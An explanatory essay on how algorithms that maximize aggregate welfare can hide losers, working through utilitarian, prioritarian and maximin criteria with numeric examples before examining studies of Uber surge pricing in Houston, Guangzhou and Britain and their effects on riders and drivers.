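# Who pays when AI optimizes aggregate welfare in heterogeneous populations

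## How an average can rise while some people lose

An algorithm optimizes aggregate welfare when it selects the option that leaves a group best off in total or on average. Public institutions and aid organizations use or study such methods to decide who receives cash, housing help or a donor organ. Companies run pricing and matching systems for their own purposes, and economists then assess how the results affect total or average welfare. The people affected are heterogeneous, meaning they differ in income, health and taste, so the option with the highest total will often help some of them and hurt others, and the total does not show who gains or loses.

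Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from welfare economics, which judges policies as well as predicting their effects. *Welfare*, or utility, is a number for how well off a person is under a given outcome, and it can stand for money, years of life or satisfaction, depending on the application. A *social welfare function* is a rule that turns everyone's welfare into one number, which an algorithm can maximize. Adler and Norheim (2022), in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, trace the concept to a 1938 article by the economist Abram Bergson. To compare outcomes, an analyst writes each one as a list of welfare numbers, one per person, and uses the function to rank the lists.

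### Three people and three policies

Rosa, Sam and Tess can live under one of three policies, with these levels of welfare:

| Policy | Rosa | Sam | Tess | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 2 | 18 | 6.00 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 4 | 17 | 5.67 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5.00 |

Suppose C is in force and an algorithm that maximizes the average replaces it with A. Rosa's welfare doubles and Sam's rises by one unit, while Tess's falls from 5 to 2. The average still rises 20%, from 5 to 6, so anyone who looks only at the average will miss Tess's loss.

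The *utilitarian criterion* is to choose the outcome with the largest sum of welfare, which here is A. A unit of welfare counts the same whoever receives it. Using the average instead of the sum can give a different answer only if a policy changes the number of people.

Under *maximin*, the best option is the one whose worst-off person has the highest welfare. The lowest welfare is 2 under A, 4 under B and 5 under C, so C is best. Economists adopted the criterion under the influence of the philosopher John Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, they took some time to notice that Rawls had applied it to "primary goods" (things such as rights and income), not to utility. A refinement called leximin breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on.

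The *prioritarian criterion* lies between these two. It chooses the outcome with the largest sum after giving more weight to gains for worse-off people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the exact definition: the criterion applies to each person's welfare a function that always rises, but ever more slowly, and adds up the results. With the square root as the function, the sums are 7.03 for A, 7.10 for B and 6.71 for C, so B comes first. Going from A to B, Rosa loses three units and Tess gains only two, but Tess's rise from 2 to 4 adds 0.59 to the sum of square roots, while Rosa's fall from 10 to 7 subtracts 0.52.

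Any function of that shape will do, so prioritarianism is a family of criteria. The best-known branch has a dial:

W = Σ w^(1−g) / (1−g)

Here w is one person's welfare, Σ means adding over everyone, and g, which is zero or more, sets the priority given to the worse off. Adler and Norheim call this the Atkinson function, after Anthony Atkinson, who arrived at it in 1970 while looking for a measure of income inequality that stays the same when every income doubles. At g = 0 the formula is the plain sum. At g = 0.5 it is twice the sum of square roots, which gives the same ranking as the sum of square roots. At g = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the sum of logarithms replaces it, because w^(1−g)/(1−g), minus a constant that does not affect the ranking, approaches log w as g approaches 1.

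A *welfare weight* is how much one extra unit for a given person counts in the social welfare function. In the Atkinson function, it equals 1/w^g. Under policy A, a small gain for Tess at 2 therefore counts 2.2 times as much as the same gain for Rosa at 10 if g is 0.5, five times as much if g is 1, and 625 times as much if g is 4.

The raw scores are awkward to compare, since they change scale with g and turn negative above g = 1. Economists get around this with the "equally distributed equivalent", the level of welfare that would produce the same score if all three people had it:

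| Priority to the worse off | A | B | C | First choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 0 (plain sum) | 6.00 | 5.67 | 5.00 | A |
| g = 0.5 (square roots) | 5.48 | 5.59 | 5.00 | B |
| g = 1 (logarithms) | 4.93 | 5.52 | 5.00 | B |
| g = 4 | 2.84 | 5.06 | 5.00 | B |
| g = 5 | 2.62 | 4.93 | 5.00 | C |
| Maximin | 2.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | C |

A ranks first until g reaches about 0.4. B then leads until C overtakes it between 4 and 5. At g = 4, the formula adds up inverse cubes and divides by −3, so the option with the smaller sum of inverse cubes ranks higher. That is B, with 0.0232 against 0.0240 for C. At g = 5, the formula uses inverse fourth powers, and C ranks higher, with a sum of 0.00480 against 0.00509 for B. C needs such a high g because, compared with B, it takes two units from Rosa and one from Sam to give Tess one.

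As g grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin, but the two can still differ when g is in the hundreds. A fourth policy, for example, puts Rosa and Sam at 100 and Tess at 4.99. Maximin favors C over this policy because C's lowest value is 0.01 higher. The Atkinson function favors C only when g exceeds about 550.

The *price of fairness* is the share of total welfare lost by choosing by a criterion other than the highest total. Choosing B instead of A lowers total welfare from 18 units to 17, a loss of 5.6%. Choosing C instead lowers it to 15, a loss of 16.7%.

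Philosophers came to the priority idea through a case about a family deciding where to live. Thomas Nagel invented the case, and Derek Parfit put numbers on it in a 1991 lecture. A healthy child would have a welfare of 25 in the suburbs and 20 in the city. A sick sibling would have 9 in the suburbs and 10 in the city, where there is treatment. The suburbs have the larger total, 34 against 30, and still come out ahead if we add the square roots or logarithms of the children's welfare instead. The city comes out ahead only when g, the degree of priority given to the worse off, is at least about 1.9, so a prioritarian could still choose the suburbs.

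Unlike the plain sum, every prioritarian view satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle, which holds that transferring welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it narrows the gap and no welfare is lost. If we start from policy A and move three units from Rosa to Tess, the list becomes 7, 6, 5. The total stays at 18, so a utilitarian is indifferent, but every prioritarian counts the change as an improvement. Policy B makes the same transfer but loses one of the three units. The choice of g determines how much loss a prioritarian accepts.

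### What the numbers take for granted

All these calculations put Rosa's 10 and Tess's 2 on the same scale. If an analyst decides that a unit on Tess's questionnaire is worth twice a unit on the others' and doubles her numbers, the sums become 20, 21 and 20, and the utilitarian choice moves from A to B, although nothing in anyone's life has changed. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought that comparisons of welfare between people had "no meaning", a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* connects with the neoclassical economics of the time. Sen and others later brought such comparisons back into the theory, because without them one cannot say who is worst off.

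The Atkinson function's ranking also depends on where the zero point of welfare is set. If we add 10 to everybody's welfare, perhaps because we decide the old zero point was too high, the sum still favors A and maximin still favors C. But the sums of square roots become 11.94 for A and 11.86 for B, so the choice at g = 0.5 changes from B back to A. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, therefore list a ratio scale, meaning one with a true zero, like length or weight, among the choices that anyone using this function has to make. The zero is obvious for years of life but far from obvious for satisfaction on a ten-point scale.

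### Envy

A different test does not use the common scale. An allocation is *envy-free* if no one would rather have what another person received, judging by their own preferences.

Rosa and Tess share ten loaves of bread and ten bottles of milk. Rosa mostly wants bread and Tess mostly wants milk. If they split everything equally, neither envies the other because their baskets are identical, but both would happily trade. If they trade so that Rosa has nine loaves and one bottle and Tess has one loaf and nine bottles, each prefers her own basket to both the equal split and the other's basket, so this allocation is also envy-free. But if Tess then develops Rosa's taste for bread, she will envy Rosa's basket even though the allocation hasn't changed.

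The test is to ask Rosa and Tess separately whether each would swap baskets with the other. Nobody has to compare Rosa's satisfaction with Tess's, and doubling Tess's welfare numbers would not change her answer. But welfare numbers alone cannot show whether there is envy, which here means preferring someone else's basket to one's own, not resentment. Under policy C all three people are at 5, yet Tess might still prefer Rosa's basket. Tess could also be ill and far worse off than Rosa without wanting anything in Rosa's basket.

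Because an equal split passes the test so easily, economists usually pair the test with efficiency, which means that no rearrangement would help one person without hurting another. In *Equity, envy, and efficiency*, Varian (1974) called an allocation "fair" if it is both envy-free and efficient. The standard way to reach one is a competitive market in which everyone starts with the same budget. Nobody envies another person's basket, because each person could have bought it and chose not to. The guarantee weakens when the goods have to come from people's own work. If skills are unequal and some highly skilled people strongly dislike working, there may be no allocation that is both efficient and envy-free, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on economic justice explains.

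### Winners who could pay and winners who do

A change that leaves someone better off and no one worse off is a *Pareto improvement*. We can identify one without weighting or comparing different people's welfare, and in principle it should pass a unanimous vote, but such changes are rare. None of the three policies is a Pareto improvement on another, because Rosa does best under A and Tess does best under C.

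In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a test for whether a change that leaves some people worse off can still count as an improvement. Under Kaldor's test, it does if the winners could compensate the losers afterwards and still come out ahead. Under Hicks's test, it does if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give the change up. Feldman notes in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* that the criterion is also called the "potential Pareto improvement" test, because the payments are theoretical. Hicks did not recommend that losers always receive them.

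If the welfare numbers are thousands of dollars, people can transfer them to one another. Moving from C to A gains Rosa 5 and Sam 1 and loses Tess 3. If Rosa gave Tess 3 out of her gain, the result would be 7 for Rosa, 6 for Sam and 5 for Tess. This would be a Pareto improvement over C, because Rosa and Sam would be better off and Tess no worse off. If Rosa keeps the money, the result is 10, 6 and 2. The move passes the Kaldor-Hicks test in both cases, because the test requires only that the payment be possible. When welfare is measured in years of life, the payment can only be imagined, because a patient who gains ten years from an operation cannot give three of them to a patient who did not get it.

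The compensation tests can also be logically inconsistent, since the same test can rank one situation above another and the second above the first, depending on how one works out the hypothetical payments. Tibor Scitovsky proposed in 1941 that a change should pass both Kaldor's version and Hicks's, but the combined test can still produce circular rankings.

### Compared with what

We can't say who loses under policy B until we name a *baseline*, the alternative arrangement against which gains and losses are measured. If B replaces A, Rosa drops from 10 to 7 while Tess gains 2. If B replaces C, Tess drops from 5 to 4 while the other two gain. Everyone's welfare under B is the same in both cases.

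The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidelines for economic analysis, EPA (2024), define the baseline as the state of the economy without the regulation and measure every effect as a difference from it. In the UK, the government's *Green Book* (2026) requires civil servants to keep a "business as usual" option through to the final comparison, even if it meets none of the proposal's objectives. Business as usual is a forecast of what happens if current arrangements continue, so it can differ from last year's conditions. If Tess was at 5 last year but would fall to 1 with no change of policy, the 2 she gets under A is a gain.

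A baseline for the whole economy does not show who loses. Commenting in June 2023 on a draft of Circular A-4, the American guidance for regulators, Whittington argued that an analyst who wants to study distribution needs a baseline that describes each affected party's condition. The government finalized the revised circular that November, and the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025, according to *Guidance Is Not Enough*, an article in the *Journal of Benefit-Cost Analysis*.

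The status quo is only one possible baseline for judging who loses. Researchers who study scarce aid often compare an algorithm with a lottery. Fair-division theorists sometimes ask whether anyone gets less than they would from an equal split. The choice of baseline matters most for new services, where there is no earlier arrangement and each side can pick the comparison that suits it.

### A dollar is a dollar

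Because welfare is harder to observe than prices, much applied work measures it in money. *Consumer surplus* is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they paid. *Total surplus*, the usual welfare measure for markets, is consumer surplus plus sellers' profits.

Suppose a shop has one portable generator left after a storm, priced at $100. Rosa, who earns $100,000 a year, would pay up to $400 for it. Tess, who earns $20,000 and needs to keep her insulin cold, would pay up to $150. Selling to Rosa creates a consumer surplus of $300 and selling to Tess creates $50, so an algorithm that maximizes surplus sends the generator to Rosa. Willingness to pay depends on how much money people have as well as how much they want something, and total surplus counts a dollar of Rosa's the same as a dollar of Tess's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on economic justice says such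 criteria are typically biased in favor of the rich for this reason, and that many practitioners of cost-benefit analysis still use them despite decades of criticism from specialists.

One remedy is to give more weight to poorer people's dollars. In *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, HM Treasury assumes an elasticity of 1.0, meaning that when consumption rises by 1%, the value of an additional pound falls by 1%. It also cites outside estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. The Treasury uses the elasticity to compare richer and poorer years, but it can also be used to compare richer and poorer people. If income stands in for consumption, reasonable estimates of the elasticity lead to different decisions about who gets the generator. At 1.0, a dollar is worth five times as much to Tess as to Rosa, so Tess's $50 of surplus counts as $250 and Rosa still narrowly gets the generator. At 1.3, a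 dollar is worth about eight times as much to Tess, so her surplus counts as roughly $405 and she gets the generator.

Even a strict utilitarian would weight dollars in this way, because the same dollar produces more welfare for a poor person than for a rich one. A prioritarian also gives extra weight to the welfare itself when the person who gains it is badly off. The two adjustments are easy to confuse because both favor the poor and both often appear in an equation as a curve that flattens out.

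British officials usually add up costs and benefits in pounds where they can, then set out separately how these fall on different social groups and places. The UK government states that it does not choose projects only by their ratio of benefits to costs, so the final decision rests on judgment rather than a single formula. An algorithm does not include this second stage unless someone builds it in.

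### Systems that aim at welfare and systems that aim at profit

Some algorithms include welfare in their objective. Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) study a typical one in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*. Each person has a welfare score between 0 and 1, helping one person costs a fixed amount, the budget is limited, and the goal is to maximize the sum of the scores. They grade an allocation by its "regret", the difference between the improvement it achieves and the largest improvement possible within the budget, and they also compare allocations with aid given at random. In their model, help raises everyone's score by the same amount, except that no score can go above 1. Helping the people with the lowest scores first therefore also produces the largest sum, so a utilitarian and a prioritarian would choose the same people. The two criteria conflict when the people who would gain most are not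 the ones who have least.

Baumann (2025) observes in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that developers could design AI systems for social good and measure their success accordingly, but that most commercial deployments have other objectives. Baumann also worked on a system designed for social good, which helps Allegheny County in Pennsylvania direct rental assistance. A retailer that sets prices by algorithm, by contrast, aims for revenue or profit, and any effect on its customers' welfare is a by-product.

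A firm that maximizes profit may or may not maximize total surplus as a by-product. Suppose it sells an app that costs nothing to copy, at one price for everybody, and Rosa would pay up to $10 for it and Tess up to $4. The firm would earn $10 by selling one copy at $10, but only $8 by selling two at $4. It therefore charges $10 and Tess goes without, so total surplus is $10 when it could have been $14. If Tess would instead pay up to $6, the firm can earn $12 by selling two copies at $6, so it cuts its price and both of them buy the app. Total surplus is then $16, the most it could be, and $4 of it goes to Rosa.

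When a welfare-maximizing program passes Tess over, it has weighed her loss against larger gains to other people, and one can argue about the weights. In the first version of the app example, the firm was not using a social welfare function, so it never counted her loss, and changing the weights in such a function would not help her.

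## Surge pricing and driver pay at Uber

The ride-hailing company Uber uses surge pricing to raise fares when and where passengers outnumber free cars. Uber designed it to keep its own market working, not to maximize a social welfare function. Economists have since estimated how it affects passengers, drivers and the company.

The fullest description comes from Castillo (2020), *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, an October 2020 draft of a paper published in *Econometrica* five years later. In Houston in the spring of 2017, a ride cost a booking fee of $2.30 plus a base fare of $1.00, $0.87 a mile and $0.11 a minute. Uber applied a multiplier, which changed with supply and demand, to everything except the booking fee. For a ten-mile ride expected to take 20 minutes, the passenger paid $14.20 at a multiplier of 1 and $20.15 at a multiplier of 1.5. Uber kept the booking fee and, on average,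 26.3% of the rest, so the driver's pay rose from $8.77 to $13.16.

Uber divided the city into hexagons about 400 meters across and recalculated the fare multiplier for each hexagon every two minutes, using the number of free drivers nearby and the number of people opening the app. About 78% of those people saw a multiplier of 1. Higher values were usually below 2 and rarely above 3.

A high surge multiplier puts some passengers off and attracts drivers, who can see the multipliers on a map. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners* (Lu, Frazier and Kislev, 2018) compares drivers who lost the map during an outage in ten large cities with drivers who could still see it. Seeing the map explained between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. Which driver gets which trip is a separate decision, covered in the next section.

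### The wild goose chase

In most markets, a price that is too low leaves some buyers with nothing. On a ride-hailing app it can also reduce the number of rides that the same drivers are able to give. Castillo, Knoepfle and Weyl (2017), in *Surge Pricing Solves the Wild Goose Chase*, explain how. (Knoepfle worked at Uber, whose data they used.)

A driver who is logged in is either waiting, driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger. Suppose there are L drivers, the average pickup takes T minutes and the average ride takes t minutes. The number of trips they can complete per minute is then

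(L − I(T)) / (t + T)

where I(T) is the number of idle drivers needed to keep the average pickup at T minutes. The top of the fraction is the number of busy drivers, and the bottom is how long each trip keeps a driver busy. Short pickups require many idle cars spread around the city. Long pickups require few, but each trip then takes up more of a driver's time.

Take 100 drivers and 15-minute rides, and suppose that 40 idle cars give three-minute pickups and that pickup time doubles whenever the number of idle cars falls to a quarter. (That is how distances behave if cars drive in straight lines across a flat city.)

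| Average pickup | Idle drivers | Busy drivers | Driver's time per trip | Trips per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 40 | 60 | 18 minutes | 200 |
| 6 minutes | 10 | 90 | 21 minutes | 257 |
| 15 minutes | 1.6 | 98.4 | 30 minutes | 197 |
| 30 minutes | 0.4 | 99.6 | 45 minutes | 133 |

When pickups take 30 minutes, nearly every driver is busy, yet together they complete about half as many trips as they would with six-minute pickups. They spend two-thirds of their working time driving to distant passengers, a situation called the wild goose chase.

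When demand is high and the price does not rise, the pool of idle cars drains because the app assigns the nearest free car to each request, however distant it is. Pickups take longer, so drivers complete fewer trips an hour and earn less. Some log off, which makes pickups even longer. Street taxis avoid this problem because they pick up whoever is standing at the curb.

Castillo and colleagues looked for the pattern in Uber trips in Manhattan between December 2016 and February 2017. For a given number of drivers, trips first rose and then fell as pickup times increased, as the formula predicts. When idle capacity dropped below a threshold derived from the theory, pickup times, cancellations and the share of unserved customers all rose steeply.

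Uber could also prevent wild goose chases by turning requests away when demand is high, or by refusing to send cars beyond a certain distance. But turning requests away makes the service unreliable, and limiting the distance leaves passengers waiting without knowing when a car will come. DiDi, the largest platform in China, replaced surge pricing with queues.

The remaining alternative is to charge one price all week, set high enough for the busiest hours. In the main simulation for Manhattan, a platform that maximized welfare but had to charge a single price would choose one near the top of its surge-pricing range, at the 92nd percentile. Compared with that price, surge pricing would raise fares a little at the busiest times and cut them a lot at quiet ones. The lower fares would benefit passengers but could hurt drivers, whose income depends on fares.

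### Who gained in Houston

Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, estimates that surge pricing raises total welfare by 2.15% of gross revenue, compared with uniform pricing. Riders gain 3.57% of gross revenue, while drivers lose 0.98% and the platform loses 0.50% in current profits. The October 2020 draft implies an average fare of about $12, on which riders gain 43 cents, drivers lose 12 cents and Uber loses 6 cents.

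Riders' gains are small compared with the value of having the service at all. *Ride Hailing and Urban Transportation*, a recent review of the research, cites an estimate that UberX passengers got $1.60 of consumer surplus for every dollar they spent.

The numbers come from a simulation, because no city ran the two pricing systems side by side. The data cover about half a million trips in central Houston between March 16 and April 8, 2017, and include the positions of riders and drivers every few seconds. Castillo could leave competition out of the model because Lyft, Uber's main American rival, had left the city. The results may therefore not apply to cities with two platforms.

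In the version of the model set out in Castillo's October 2020 draft, a rider first decides whether to open the app, based on the usual prices and waits. The rider then sees a price p and a pickup time w, and requests the trip if

a + b·p + c·w + e > 0

Here a is the average value of such a trip compared with the next best way to travel. The negative numbers b and c measure how much the rider dislikes paying and waiting, and e covers everything else. Dividing c by b gives how much the rider would pay to avoid a minute of waiting.

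Estimating b is hard because fares are high exactly when many people want a ride. Castillo got around this by using the software's rounding of multipliers to the nearest tenth. Conditions that justified 1.24 and 1.26 were almost the same, but one rider might see 1.2 and the other 1.3, so the difference in their behavior shows how price affects demand. To estimate c, Castillo compared riders in the same hexagon at the same moment whose pickup times differed, for example because a driver had to go around the block to reach one of them.

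Riders valued a minute at $2.63 on average, or $158 an hour. Some were hurrying to an airport, sharing the ride, or spending an employer's money. Estimates from Prague are lower. Castillo found the same pattern of winners and losers with a lower value of time.

Drivers in the model start work if they expect to earn more per hour than their time is worth elsewhere, and they tend to move toward areas where earnings are higher. Their surplus is what they earn beyond the cost of running the car and the value of their time. Castillo used experiments in five Latin American cities and in Boston to set how strongly riders and drivers respond to lasting changes in fares and pay. Trying a wide range of other values changed the sizes of the effects but not the main pattern.

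### Why drivers lose

Whether drivers lose from surge pricing depends on the uniform price it is compared with. If uniform pricing had the same average multiplier, surge pricing would make everyone better off, with a total gain of about 6.4% of gross revenue. Most of the gain would go to riders, and drivers and Uber would gain a little.

But if Uber had to charge one price, it would not keep the same average; it would raise the price to avoid wild goose chases. In the October 2020 draft, Castillo assumes that Uber would choose the level that is best for riders, because the fares it charged were at that level. This gives a multiplier of 1.253 at every hour of the week. Under surge pricing, most people who opened the app paid no surcharge, so compared with the single price, drivers lose the extra quarter on many quiet-hour fares. This loss outweighs their gains from a better-run market.

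Those benefits are small for two reasons. First, surge pricing saves drivers about five times as many minutes per trip as it saves riders, but in the model a driver's minute is worth average earnings after car expenses, slightly above the minimum wage, while a rider's is worth $2.63. Riders therefore get more of the measured gain from saved time. Second, when cars are scarce, surge pricing gives them to the people willing to pay most instead of to whoever is nearby. That raises riders' surplus but does little for drivers, who earn about as much from one passenger as from another.

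Castillo argues that Uber chose a system that reduces its current profit in order to keep customers. Its fares were far below the level that would maximize short-run profit. They were also below the level that would maximize total welfare, which was an average multiplier of 1.35 to 1.4.

### Gains and losses within each group

Riders at every income level gain from surge pricing, according to Castillo. In the October 2020 draft, which estimated riders' incomes from where they seemed to live, poorer riders gained most because they care more about low fares. The richest riders, who would have paid more for faster pickups, were roughly indifferent. Castillo's January 2020 draft did find that surge pricing hurt people who wanted rides when prices peaked, during a couple of hours on Friday afternoon and around midday on Saturday.

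Among drivers, those who work long hours lose the most, especially women. The October 2020 draft suggests that this is partly because surge pricing raises earnings at busy times and lowers them at quiet ones, and those who drive all day cannot avoid the quiet hours. That does not by itself explain why women lose more.

### How the estimates changed

The results in Castillo's paper changed a good deal over several versions. The economics blog Marginal Revolution posted the abstract of an early version in *Who benefits from Uber surge pricing?* (2019). All figures here are percentages of gross revenue.

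| Version | Total | Riders | Drivers | Uber | Total minus the three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | +3.66 | +6.52 | −1.63 | −1.18 | −0.05 |
| January 2020 | +3.53 | +6.97 | −1.97 | −1.42 | −0.05 |
| October 2020 | +1.59 | +5.25 | −1.81 | −1.77 | −0.08 |
| September 2025 | +2.15 | +3.57 | −0.98 | −0.50 | +0.06 |

Riders gain and drivers and Uber lose in all four versions, but the sizes of the effects vary. The drivers' loss in the published paper is about half of what it was in the January 2020 version, and the total effect ranges from 1.59% to 3.66% across versions. The direction of the effects is therefore more reliable than their exact size.

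In the January 2020 draft, Castillo assumed that Uber maximized a weighted sum of its own profit, rider surplus and driver surplus, with weights chosen to fit the prices it charged. In the October draft, Castillo assumed that it maximized rider surplus alone. Castillo also ran the October model with a weighted sum and got very similar results, so this change cannot explain much of the drop in the total. The October model also let riders' responses to prices vary with their income, unlike the January one.

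The parts do not add up to the total because the total includes a fourth party. The 2020 drafts count revenue from a 2% sales tax as part of welfare, and surge pricing slightly reduced that revenue. In the published figures, the gap between the total and the sum of the parts has the opposite sign. It is 0.06, of which rounding could account for 0.02 at most. If tax revenue is still the missing part, surge pricing must slightly increase it in the published figures.

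### Could the riders pay?

Surge pricing in Houston passes the Kaldor-Hicks test because riders gain more than twice what drivers and Uber together lose. A surcharge of about 1% of fares, passed on to drivers, would roughly cover their loss and still leave riders much better off if nobody changed their behavior in response, but Uber made no such payment.

The result also holds up fairly well if poorer people's dollars count for more. Ignoring Uber's profits, the drivers' loss outweighs the riders' gain only if a driver's dollar counts more than 3.6 times as much as a rider's. With the Treasury's elasticity of 1.0, riders would need 3.6 times the drivers' income for that to happen, or 2.7 times with an elasticity of 1.3. Many riders are not that rich, and the poorer ones gain too. But this comparison treats all drivers alike, and a woman who drives full-time loses more than the average. Castillo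 also notes that even small losses might matter to people who earn little more than the minimum wage.

### Full-time and part-time drivers in two Chinese cities

A different kind of study also finds that surge pricing is worst for people who drive the most. In 2019 a Chinese platform introduced it in Guangzhou on October 11 and in nearby Shenzhen on December 11. For two months, drivers in Shenzhen could therefore serve as a comparison group. Wei Miao and colleagues analyzed 4.4 million rides by 17,400 drivers in the two cities. One of them, Christopher Tang, summarized the results in the South China Morning Post's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?*

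The average driver in Guangzhou earned 13.7% more per week than drivers in Shenzhen. But drivers crowded into rush hour to catch the higher fares, so more of them competed for each ride. They completed 8% fewer rides and earned 7% less per day, and made up for it by working 12% more days.

Part-timers, who worked 1.4 days a week on average and made up 74% of drivers, increased their hours by 17% and earned 21.3% more per week. Full-timers, who worked more than five days a week, cut their hours by 2% and earned 7.8% less. UCLA Anderson Review's *Surge Pricing's Benefits Go to a Subset of Ride-Hailing Drivers* describes full-timers as "already maxed out" on working days. Full-timers' hourly earnings fell by about 6% and part-timers' rose by about 4%, so most of the part-timers' weekly gain came from working more hours.

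The 13.7% average can mislead. It equals the average of the two groups' percentage changes with every driver counted equally (74% of 21.3, minus 26% of 7.8), but a full-timer has far more earnings to lose than a part-timer. If a day's work paid both groups about the same, drivers' combined earnings rose by at most 5%. Tang also describes the 13.7% as the growth in total revenue, which is hard to reconcile with the figures for the two groups.

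The Chinese study measures what happened to real drivers, while Castillo's relies on a simulation. But the Chinese study covers only two months, and it measures earnings rather than welfare, so it leaves out riders' gains and the value of the free time that part-timers gave up.

### Separating the fare from the driver's pay

In Houston, a higher fare automatically meant higher pay for the driver. Uber used to work similarly in Britain, charging by distance and time and keeping a fixed share of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced what it calls dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had extended the system to the rest of the country. Uber now calculates the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the route, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors it doesn't disclose. Its *take rate*, the share of the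 fare it keeps, can therefore vary from trip to trip.

Drivers could not easily check what this did to their pay. Uber removed passengers' fares from drivers' earnings reports and barred drivers from asking passengers what they paid. But British data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a nonprofit that represents gig workers, requested this data on behalf of drivers. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, analyzed the data for 258 of these drivers, which covers more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

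How much Uber drivers earn per hour depends on which hours count. Uber pays for time spent driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger. An employment tribunal, whose view the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021, also counted time when a driver is logged in and available. Binns and colleagues report both, before vehicle costs and with the earlier year adjusted for inflation:

| Hours counted | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
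|---|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Only time on the way to a pickup or on a trip | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Most of the fall comes from drivers spending more of their time waiting. The two rows imply that drivers spent about 60% of their available time on paid work in the first year and about 53% in the second. The 3% fall in hourly pay for paid work is less certain, because it is adjusted for inflation using the Retail Prices Index, which usually shows more inflation than the main consumer index.

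### What Uber keeps

Uber's mean take rate was still 25% after the switch, as the company has said, but the median rose from 25% to 29%. Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips. On others, it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid, and these trips pulled the mean down. Only 46% of drivers kept 75% or more of their fares on average.

Uber's mean take rate can also stay the same while its share of total fares grows. If Uber keeps 45% of a £40 fare and 5% of a £10 fare, its mean take rate is 25%, but it has kept £18.50 out of £50, or 37%. Binns and colleagues found that Uber did tend to take a higher percentage of higher fares. Between 2020–22 and 2023–24, the fare revenue left after paying the driver rose 38%, from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour of driving. Inflation may explain part of the increase, and Uber has to cover its other costs from this revenue.

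In the University of Oxford's *New Oxford research reveals Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off*, Reuben Binns says that "the more the customer pays, the less the driver actually earns per minute". The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers grouped trips by Uber's take rate, the share of the fare it keeps. They found higher fares and lower pay per minute in the groups with high take rates. But a trip's take rate is high when the fare is high compared with the driver's pay, so some of this pattern would appear even if fares and pay were unrelated. Grouping the trips by fare would be a better test.

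### Who lost in Britain

The researchers had data on 114 drivers for every month from a year before the change to a year after it. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. The paper describes this as a bigger drop than the one for all drivers, but average pay for all drivers fell further, from £22.20 to £19.06. The likeliest explanation is that the figures for the 114 are not adjusted for inflation, which would mean that most of them earned less even before accounting for inflation.

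The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change. Unlike in Houston and Guangzhou, the losers did not stand out by their hours, or by their years of experience. The drivers who did better accepted somewhat more of the trips Uber offered them, and somewhat more of their trips paid them around 76% of the fare.

Drivers also complained that they could no longer tell what a trip would pay. Binns and colleagues tested this by training statistical models on one year's trips and using them to predict pay in another year. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means guessing the average would have been better. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. They conclude that the change made drivers' accumulated knowledge much less useful.

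Other scores in the same table do not fit that conclusion. A model trained on 2019 data, long before dynamic pricing, scored 0.83 on 2024 data, and one trained on 2017 data scored 0.79 on 2023 data. Something specific to the 2022 data may have caused part of the collapse. In February 2022, Uber changed how it recorded fares and commissions, which also left the researchers without usable take rates for the next twelve months.

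### Limits of the audit and Uber's reply

Binns and colleagues say their design cannot isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed in the same period. Drivers at the project's workshop blamed longer waits on a recruitment drive, which could have cut their pay under the old system too. In its press release, the University of Oxford nevertheless makes the causal claim that dynamic pricing "has led to" higher fares and lower earnings. The study's sample is also small compared with the roughly 100,000 Uber drivers in the UK, and drivers unhappy with Uber may be more likely to share their data.

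Uber told the BBC that it did "not recognise the figures", according to *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. The BBC says Worker Info Exchange commissioned the study, while Oxford calls the work a collaboration. James Farrar, who heads Worker Info Exchange, is a former driver who campaigned successfully against Uber over workers' status. Uber also said that its UK drivers took home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, TaxiPoint reports, but that total does not show what anyone earned per hour. Uber said every driver is guaranteed at least the national living wage, according to GPA's *Uber drivers' earnings cut after changes to 'dynamic pricing' algorithm*, but the value of that guarantee depends on whether waiting counts as work.

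### Why a simulation and an audit can disagree

Castillo finds that surge pricing lowers average fares, while Binns and colleagues find that fares rose after dynamic pricing arrived. Both can be right because they studied different changes. Houston's surge multiplier left Uber's percentage commission unchanged, so Uber could not raise a fare without also raising the driver's pay. Castillo's estimates do not cover systems like the British one, which removed that link and so lets Uber charge passengers more and keep the difference.

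The two methods also measure different things. In a simulation, Castillo can hold the city, the weather and the number of potential drivers fixed and change only the pricing rule. This gives a causal estimate, but its accuracy depends on the model, which assumes, for instance, that drivers don't care whether they spend an hour driving in traffic or parked if the net pay is the same. An audit can establish what drivers earned without such assumptions, but not what they would have earned if Uber had kept the old system, which is what a "business as usual" baseline requires.

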